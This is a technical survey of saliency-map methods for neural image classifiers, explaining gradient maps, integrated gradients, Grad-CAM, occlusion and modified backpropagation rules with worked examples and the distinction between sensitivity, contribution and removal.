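# The limits of saliency maps for neural networks and the case for black-box explanations

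## Saliency maps and how the basic ones are computed

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each element of a model's input, that is meant to show how much each element mattered to one of the model's outputs. The model is usually a neural network that classifies photographs, so people display the scores as a heat map over the photograph, with high-scoring areas shown brighter. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names for these maps, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map. The first maps for modern image networks appeared in 2013. Many ways of computing them followed, and since about 2016 researchers have argued over how accurately the maps describe the networks.

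### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a function from numbers to numbers. To the classifier, a colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with one value for red, one for green and one for blue. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) described a typical network of the period in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Its input was a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and its output was 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

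In between sit the layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Training sets the weights and biases; nobody writes them by hand. If layers did only this, stacking them would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. So most networks pass each result through a function with a bend in it, usually the ReLU, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole calculation for a network of m layers as

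$$f(x) = W^{m}\phi\big(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^{1}x+b^{1})\dots)+b^{m-1}\big)+b^{m}$$

where $W^l$ holds the weights of layer l, $b^l$ holds its biases and $\phi$ is the ReLU or something like it.

Networks for images rely on two operations, convolution and max pooling. Convolution slides a small patch of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The results form a feature map, with large values where the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the feature map and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network had 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and pooled over neighbourhoods of 3 by 3. After five convolutional layers, the picture had become 256 feature maps of 6 by 6 values each. The early layers responded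 to corners and patches of colour, and the fifth responded to whole objects such as dogs and keyboards. The last layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit receives every value from the layer before. These layers have no grid, so they keep no explicit record of where things were in the picture.

What comes out of the final layer is one score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

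$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

with $S_c$ the logit of class c. Many saliency methods explain the logit and not the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the reason while describing a related technique, in which they generated pictures that a network scores highly for some class: the probability of a class can go up merely because the scores of the other classes go down.

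Training the network means showing it labelled pictures, measuring its error and adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This requires the derivative of the error with respect to each weight. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in a single pass from the output back towards the input. It uses the chain rule, multiplying the derivative at one layer by a local factor to get the derivative at the layer below. At a ReLU, the local factor is 1 if its input was positive and 0 if it was negative, so the signal passes back only through the units that were active. Most saliency methods use the same procedure, but they hold the trained weights fixed, start from a logit instead of the error, and continue the pass down to the pixels.

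### What people wanted from the maps

A classifier can get the right answers for a bad reason, and testing will not expose this if the test pictures share the quirk it relies on. Such models are called "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that could supposedly count. The best-known case comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They examined a classifier that was very accurate on horses and found that its heat maps highlighted the lower left corner of certain pictures, where a source tag was printed. About a fifth of the horse pictures in that widely used dataset carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out sharply weakened the classifier's decision for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. The same classifier, according to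 *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails. It was an older kind of model built on Fisher vectors, not a neural network. The maps for a neural network trained on the same pictures highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected the network.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network on pictures from an image search engine to tell doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

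Saliency maps have been used to check whether medical networks rely on shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the way published COVID-19 detectors had been trained, with positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they frequently marked the edges of the image and the laterality markers, which show which side of the patient is which and differed in style between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions in the expected direction, and did so significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep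 learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks that could identify an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time for two large systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other, so a network could predict pneumonia partly by recognizing the hospital system. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used maps to look for the parts of the image that revealed the hospital.

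Saliency maps could also reassure people that a network was using the right parts of an image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed them for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and the scores were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. They hoped specialists would use such maps to decide borderline cases. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, examined whether PilotNet, a steering network made by NVIDIA, responded to the right parts of the road. Their maps marked lane lines, parked cars and the grass at the roadside. To check the maps, they shifted the marked regions sideways while leaving the rest of the picture in place. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole picture, and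 shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

In the horse, X-ray and steering cases, the map gave researchers a suspicion or a hope about what the model was using, and they settled the question by editing the picture, which required only the model's inputs and outputs. These cases are published successes, so they don't show how often maps produce false leads. Researchers can also miss problems when they inspect maps by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds at the borders to make a picture square, and the researchers noticed this only after a program had sorted the heat maps into clusters.

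### Five basic methods

Write $x$ for the input, $x_i$ for one of its numbers and $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class c. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues is the size of the derivative:

$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

In a model that is just a weighted sum, the weights show which inputs matter. Near any given image, a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum whose weights are the derivatives of its output with respect to the inputs. Each pixel has three colour values and therefore three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole map.

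Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input itself:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. This product also gave much cleaner pictures than the gradient alone.

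Gradient maps look speckled, and the reason may be that the derivative jumps about over tiny distances. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivative for a single pixel while they altered a photograph so slightly that no person could see the difference. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivative swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of n noisy copies of the picture:

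$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than about 50 copies hardly changed them. Smilkov and colleagues also allowed that the speckle may be accurate because scattered pixels do drive the decision, in which case smoothing would remove accurate detail from the map.

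Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, addresses a different trouble: the derivative can be zero at an input that plainly matters, because the function has gone flat there. The method compares the input with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It adds up the derivatives along the straight line from one to the other:

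$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the output to be explained, which "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" takes to be a value between 0 and 1. The paper uses a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to illustrate the problem. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient map and gradient times input both give the input a score of zero. SmoothGrad barely helps, because with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.4, a fifth of the distance from 0 to 2, fewer than one noisy copy in a hundred lands on the slope. Integrated gradients, with 0 as the baseline, averages the derivative along the path from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the difference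 between the output at x = 2 and the output at the baseline. The method's attributions always sum to that difference, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path bring the sum to within 5% of the difference, and a user can check this for every map.

Grad-CAM stops the backward sweep early. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that the last convolutional layer is the best compromise in a network: its feature maps respond to whole parts of objects and still record where those parts are. Let $A^k$ be the k-th feature map of that layer and Z the number of positions in it. The method averages the derivative of the logit over each feature map to get a weight for it, then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

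$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the VGG-16 network, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph, giving a blurry map. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied this map by a sharper one from another method, guided backpropagation, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

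Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and layer-wise relevance propagation all alter the backward pass. They replace the true derivative with another rule at some layers, so the values they assign to pixels are generally not derivatives of the output.

### What each method needs to see

All of these methods require access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus also tried a method called occlusion, which does not. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell steeply, and if a ball in the same picture stayed visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". Occlusion treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs.

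| Method | What it needs from the model | Work for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map; gradient times input | Derivatives at the input | One backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | Derivatives at the input | About 50 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives at the input, and a choice of baseline | 20 to 300 backward passes |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and derivatives at a convolutional layer | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
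| Occlusion | Outputs only | One forward pass for each position of the square |

The division is less strict than the table suggests. A gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, so someone without access to the network's internals could estimate it by changing the input numbers slightly, one at a time. For one picture in Zeiler and Fergus's network, this would take 150,528 extra queries. Backpropagation computes the same gradient faster. But a Grad-CAM map can't be recovered with any number of queries, because it depends on feature maps that never appear in the output.

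### From 2013 to 2017

The gradient map, DeconvNet and the grey square all date from 2013. Guided backpropagation followed in 2014, layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015, gradient times input and Grad-CAM in 2016, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad in 2017. Researchers had to show that each new method was better than the last, but they had no agreed way to do so. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth, so they inspected the maps by eye, as earlier papers had done. They checked whether the bright pixels lay on the object and whether the map for a monkey differed from the map for a spoon beside it.

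A saliency map that looks good is only weak evidence that the map is accurate, and some of its visual detail can come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues point out that when a method multiplies its scores by the input, an edge in the picture can show up as an edge in the map even if the scores have none. If black has the value 0, such a method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on it. Display choices also matter, because a map may look almost entirely black unless the few largest values are capped.

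Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects. They drew a box around the region each map highlighted and had a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on pictures with the locations marked. Their result was respectable without that training, but the contest scored maps on how well they covered the object. A correct map of the horse classifier would have scored badly because it would have highlighted the source tag instead of the horse. Selvaraju and colleagues used a more relevant test when they compared maps with the results of occlusion on 2,510 pictures. The rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 is perfect agreement, so even the better method agreed only loosely. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish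 a faulty model from a faulty explanation, so they set out to derive a method from stated axioms.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) wrote in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that existing techniques were limited by "their heuristic nature and architectural constraints". For example, class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, works only if the network averages each of its last feature maps and feeds the averages directly into the output layer. Modifying VGG-16 to meet this requirement raised its classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%.

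The charge that a method is "heuristic" is more serious. It means that someone adopted a rule for its results without stating what its output measures. Some such choice is hard to avoid because, as Wang and colleagues note, a map has as many unknown scores as the input has elements and only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many maps add up to the prediction. Among backpropagation methods, Fong and Vedaldi exempt the gradient map from the charge because its scores are defined as rates of change of the logit. Grad-CAM's final ReLU has no comparable justification. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative values probably belong to other classes, and they add that without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlight more than the target class and locate objects less well. These are reasons to prefer the resulting map, but they don't establish what quantity a score of 0.8 measures.

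## Three meanings of an important pixel

A bright pixel on a heat map can mean at least three things. The class score might be sensitive to small changes in the pixel, the pixel might account for a large share of the score, or removing the pixel might lower the score. People call a pixel "important" in all three cases, but these are different quantities and can give completely different results even in a model with two inputs.

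### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

Let f be the output to be explained, x the input and x′ the baseline.

- The sensitivity of f to an input is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as that input moves slightly.
- The contribution of an input is its share of f(x) − f(x′), where the shares of all the inputs add up to the whole difference.
- The removal effect of an input is the drop in f when that input alone goes back to its baseline value.

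Sensitivity is the only one of the three that needs no baseline. Contribution is the least settled, because its definition fixes the total but not how to divide it among the pixels.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) separates sensitivity from contribution with an example about savings. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. Suppose the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. The contributions, measured from a baseline of zero, are 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, so most of the final capital comes from the first. The two measures rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings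 are correct. Removal gives the same figures as contribution here, but only because the model is a weighted sum.

The field's vocabulary makes the quantities easy to confuse. Smilkov and colleagues use "sensitivity map" for every kind of saliency map, including integrated gradients. Under Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom Sensitivity(a), if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. This axiom concerns contribution, and the gradient fails it. Ancona and colleagues define Sensitivity-n, which concerns removal. From here on, "sensitivity" means only the derivative.

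### The gradient of a linear classifier

Simonyan and colleagues motivated the gradient map with a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b. They thought it was obvious that the size of each weight defines the importance of its pixel. Four years later one of them, Vedaldi, argued against this reading in a paper with Fong. The gradient of a linear classifier is w for every image, so photographs of a robin and a truck produce the same map as a blank frame. The map therefore can't show which parts of a particular photograph mattered. Likewise, the gradient of the savings model is (1.05, 10) even for a person who put nothing into the second investment.

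Fong and Vedaldi trace the problem to the kind of change a gradient describes. It covers small changes to the pixels in any direction, and in a linear model such a change has the same effect whatever image it starts from. Someone looking for the regions that a classifier used is more interested in deleting parts of the image. Fong and Vedaldi therefore multiply the image by a mask m, with one number per pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. They then take the derivative with respect to the mask, starting from the intact image:

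$$\left.\frac{\partial f(m\odot x)}{\partial m_i}\right|_{m=1} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The result is gradient times input. For the linear classifier it equals wᵢxᵢ, which is large only when the weight and the pixel value are both large, so the map now depends on the image. The scores add up to f(x) − f(0), and each score equals the drop in the output when its pixel is set to zero. So for a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient times input gives both the contribution and the removal effect.

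The repair implicitly introduces a baseline, because it treats a pixel value of zero as "deleted". The colour that zero represents depends on how the images were preprocessed. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on zero-centred images, so for that network a zero pixel has the average value from the training set rather than black.

In a nonlinear network, the gradient does vary from image to image. Fong and Vedaldi think this reduces the problem without removing it, and they give the remaining problem as one reason gradient maps are so diffuse, with strong responses in places that contain nothing obvious. Another possible reason is noise in the gradient, which grows with the network's depth.

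Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting an input to zero by extending the local slope in a straight line, so it can be far off when the model is nonlinear. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the score are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01, but the slope is now 1, so the score is 10.01, about a thousand times the output. The bias gets a score of −10, which accounts for the difference but never appears on a heat map.

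### Saturation

The flattening that makes the gradient fail in the one-ReLU network is called saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a smooth example, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), whose slope never reaches zero. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993. The slope, 5exp(−5x), is only 0.034 at x = 1, and gradient times input is also 0.034 because the input is 1. Both methods therefore give a tiny score to an input that produced the entire output.

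The slope at x = 0 is 5, nearly 150 times the slope at x = 1, so the gradient is largest when the feature is absent and shrinks as the evidence accumulates. This makes sense for a measure of sensitivity, since one more unit of evidence changes little once the output is near its maximum. But a map of the evidence should do nearly the opposite and show larger values where there is more evidence.

The softmax at the end of a classifier also saturates as the probability approaches 1. The derivative of a softmax probability P with respect to its own logit is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99. Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids this, but units inside the network can still saturate.

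The gradient can also be zero at a peak. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) considers detectors that score how unusual a data point is. This score can reach a local maximum between two clusters of normal data. A gradient map would assign zero to every variable there, even though the point is more anomalous than all its neighbours. The paper attributes this to the fact that sensitivity analysis explains a function's variation, not its value.

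Removal works well in the one-input exponential example, where setting x to 0 lowers the output by 0.993. This result might suggest deleting inputs one at a time and measuring the change in score as an alternative to gradients.

### Inputs that can replace each other

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje also give a small network for which deleting inputs one at a time fails. It computes

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

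and the input is (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Either input is enough by itself to bring the output to 1, much as either of two headlights might be enough for a network to recognise a car. Since x₁ + x₂ is 2, well past the ceiling, both derivatives are 0. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves the output at 1, and so does setting x₂ to 0. Setting both to 0 lowers the output by 1. The gradient and one-at-a-time removal therefore agree that neither input matters, although together they account for everything.

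Integrated gradients handles this case better. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α and the output is min(1, 2α). The derivative with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches ½, and 0 after that. Each input gets a score of 1 × ½ = ½, and the two scores add up to 1, the full change in the output.

But we can't tell from a score of one half what removing an input would do. Sarpong and Commey work through the product f = x₁x₂ with the same input and baseline. Both inputs are necessary here, and integrated gradients again gives each one half.

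| At (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0) | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to each input | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one input | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for each input | ½ | ½ |

Deleting either input has no effect on the first model's output but destroys the second's. The contributions are the same in both models, so nobody could tell from them which model produced the map.

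No formula for the scores can avoid this problem. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), scores that matched every removal would have to be 0 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ but add up to 1, which is impossible. More generally, a model with N inputs has 2ᴺ − 1 groups of inputs that someone could remove, but a saliency map has only N scores. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n inputs, the scores add up to the effect of removing the group. Deleting inputs one at a time satisfies it for n = 1 by construction, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline satisfies it for n = N. Ancona and colleagues prove that both of these methods, as well as gradient times input and two other backpropagation methods, satisfy it for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

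They also looked for the effect in trained networks. For one handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and one-at-a-time removal did not. They then deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them. The one-at-a-time ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions the integrated gradients ranking had changed it more. Which method did better depended on how many pixels were removed, though a person comparing the two maps by eye would probably have picked a winner.

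In a broader test, Ancona and colleagues drew a hundred random groups of inputs for each group size and measured how well the summed scores correlated with the effect of removing the group. They averaged the results over a thousand examples per dataset. When the scores came from removing inputs one at a time, the correlation fell steadily as the groups grew, in every experiment. The methods generally disagreed, except on a very shallow network that classified film reviews, which was so close to linear that they all gave equivalent results.

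Photographs are highly redundant, so removing pixels one at a time is likely to run into the same trouble. Occlusion with a grey square helps because it removes a group of neighbouring pixels, but the result then depends on the size of the square. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

### What integrated gradients guarantees and what it costs

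The sum of the scores comes out right for a simple reason. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a point along the line from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of the derivatives of f, each multiplied by the distance its input travels. Adding up the slope along the line recovers the total rise:

$$f(x)-f(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

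This property is called completeness. In the exponential example, the average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.993, which equals the rise in the output, so the flat end of the curve no longer hides the input's contribution.

Completeness matters most when people use the output as a number. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer might want the amounts attributed to each factor to add up to the bill. Derivatives don't generally add up to the output. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) points out that squared derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, which is not directly related to the amount of evidence for a class.

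The guarantee covers only the sum of the scores, so a method that gave the entire difference to one corner pixel would also be complete. Integrated gradients divides the difference according to a chosen path, and other paths can give different divisions. In min(1, x₁ + x₂), raising x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ gives all the credit to x₁, because the output has already reached its maximum when x₂ starts to change. Reversing the order gives all the credit to x₂, and both divisions are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role in the function and have equal values.

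That argument is persuasive for interchangeable inputs with equal values, but less so otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves give the awkward example of f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), again with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 and gives x₂ a score of 0. Yet setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be raised, assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. But integrated gradients gives the wrong answer for a user who takes a score of 0 to mean that an input can be removed without changing the output.

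The other drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline for x₁x₂ is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the scores change from one half each to 0 and 1, since only x₂ now differs between the baseline and the input. The baseline also determines which inputs the path passes through. A line from a black image to a photograph passes through darkened copies of the photograph, and Sarpong and Commey warn that the early part of such a line may lie outside the network's training data, where training has not constrained its gradients.

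### When integrated gradients is zero too

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that integrated gradients can fail in flat regions just as the gradient does. Their paper, which proposes a method for tracing a language model's output to the words in its prompt, gives the example f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with input (0, 0) and baseline (−1, −1). Along the line from the baseline to the input, the quantity inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2. It stays negative, so the output and both derivatives remain 0, and both inputs get a score of 0. But increasing x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1, so the function depends on x₁.

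The arithmetic is right, but it is debatable whether this is a failure. The output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so there is no difference to divide, and completeness still holds. Zero is a reasonable contribution for each input. The scores miss the effect of a large move away from the input in a direction that doesn't lead to the baseline, but none of the three quantities in this section measures that. Pramanik and colleagues propose adding second derivatives, which can detect curvature where the slope is zero. In this example the second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero, because the function is constant around that point. Pramanik and colleagues also describe smooth functions in which the whole path runs through a nearly flat region. Completeness applies there too, since tiny slopes along the path add up to a tiny difference in output.

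The example does rule out one inference. A score of zero from integrated gradients doesn't mean that the model ignores the input.

### A defence of the gradient map

The gradient is correct in all of these examples. In the linear classifier, a small change to a pixel has the same effect on every image, and the exponential function is almost flat at x = 1. The gradient map measures sensitivity exactly, and the mistake is to read it as a map of contributions.

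Simonyan and colleagues made that step in two consecutive sentences. They first described the gradient, correctly, as indicating which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. They then wrote that one can expect such pixels to correspond to the object's location. This expectation is a hypothesis about photographs and networks that doesn't follow from the definition of a derivative.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested the distinction on the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known. The system has three variables and traces a chaotic path around two lobes. They trained a network to predict its state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9999. They then computed three references from the equations alone, one each for sensitivity, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The seven methods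 and three references fell into three groups, with each reference in the group it was built to match. Correlations between the sensitivity group and the group containing gradient times input ranged from −0.08 to 0.02. Ignoring the signs of the scores raised them to at most 0.35.

Some of this agreement is built in, because each reference uses the same formula as its method, with the derivatives of the true equations in place of the network's. The near-zero correlation between the groups is more informative, and it has a physical explanation. Midway between the lobes, a small change in x or y can send the system to the other lobe, so sensitivity is highest there. But x and y are close to zero at that point, so gradient times input gives them scores near zero.

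Meteorologists have long used the same derivative, which they call adjoint sensitivity, to find where small changes in today's weather would most affect a forecast. It also suits the investor deciding where to put one more dollar, and someone looking for the smallest change that would fool a classifier. Even for these uses, the derivative is exact only for the model. Higgs and colleagues found that their network's sensitivities could differ most from the physical sensitivities in the places where its forecasts were best.

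The defence has a practical limit, because a derivative describes only changes small enough for the function to stay nearly straight. Smilkov and colleagues recorded swings in the derivative that suggest this range can be tiny in an image classifier. A gradient map of such a network is still exact, but it may describe only changes too small for anyone to see.

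## Modified backpropagation rules and what they compute

The gradient map has an exact meaning, though people often misread it. Several popular methods use other rules on the backward pass, usually ones that discard negative values. Their maps look much cleaner than gradient maps but no longer have that exact meaning. Two analyses, from 2018 and 2020, showed what most of these rules compute, and the maps these rules produce depend very little on which class the user asked about.

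### Three rules at a ReLU

Let y be the number that a ReLU receives on the forward pass. On the backward pass, a signal R arrives from the layer above, and the method's rule determines the signal T that continues downwards. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, put the rules of three methods into a common form:

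$$T_{\text{gradient}} = R\cdot \mathbb 1[y>0], \qquad T_{\text{DeconvNet}} = \max(0,R), \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \max(0,R)\cdot \mathbb 1[y>0]$$

Here 𝟙[y>0] is 1 if y is positive and 0 otherwise. The true gradient blocks the signal wherever the unit was inactive. DeconvNet ignores whether the unit was active and blocks the signal wherever it is negative. Guided backpropagation does both, so it lets through the fewest values:

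| Forward input y | Signal from above R | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus introduced DeconvNet to show which input pattern caused a given activation. They ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer. Max pooling can't be undone exactly, so they recorded the location of each maximum, using what they called switches, and put the values back in those places. They then applied a ReLU to the signal and passed it through flipped copies of the network's filters. Simonyan and colleagues soon noticed that this was almost the same as computing a gradient. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) compare the two procedures in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* and find that only the ReLU step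 differs.

Zeiler and Fergus set negative values in the backward signal to zero because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of one shouldn't be negative either. This reasoning applies if the backward signal is a reconstruction of a feature map, but not if it is supposed to measure influence on the output, because influence can be negative.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, developed guided backpropagation after DeconvNet failed to produce sharp, recognisable pictures from the higher layers of their network, which had no max pooling and therefore no switches. This fixed the problem by combining DeconvNet's rule with the gradient's rule. They acknowledged that the result was "an imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true gradient. They argued that the combination blocks signals from neurons that reduce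 the activation being visualised, and offered the sharper pictures as evidence. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the methods on two photographs and also took the sharpness of guided backpropagation as clear progress. The method was still in use years later, for example in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which explains that a pixel stands out only if it is connected to the output by a path along which every unit is active and every derivative is positive.

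DeconvNet and guided backpropagation discard negative signals at each ReLU as they propagate backward, so they miss evidence that raises the output by lowering a hidden unit. In the one-ReLU network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), for example, raising x between 0 and 1 lowers the hidden unit, which raises the output. At x = 0.5 the true derivative is (−1) × (−1) = 1, but the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, so both methods discard it and give the only input a score of zero.

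### Rules that share out the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead aims to break a prediction down into the contributions of single pixels (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*). It starts with the class score at the output and distributes it among the units of each layer below in turn, until it reaches the pixels. *What is relevant in a text document?* states that the relevance in each layer must add up to the class score.

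The constraint fixes the total in each layer but leaves open how to divide it. Let $z_{ij}$ be the amount that lower unit i contributes to upper unit j, which is the output of unit i times the connecting weight. The basic LRP rule divides the relevance of unit j in proportion to these amounts. The z⁺ rule does the same with the positive amounts only:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j \quad\text{(basic)}, \qquad R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0,z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,z_{kj})}\,R_j \quad (z^+)$$

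Suppose three units contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a unit above them, whose output and relevance are both 3. The basic rule assigns the three units relevances of 3, 1 and −1, while the z⁺ rule assigns them 2.25, 0.75 and 0. Both sets add up to 3, but the z⁺ rule ignores the third unit's negative contribution.

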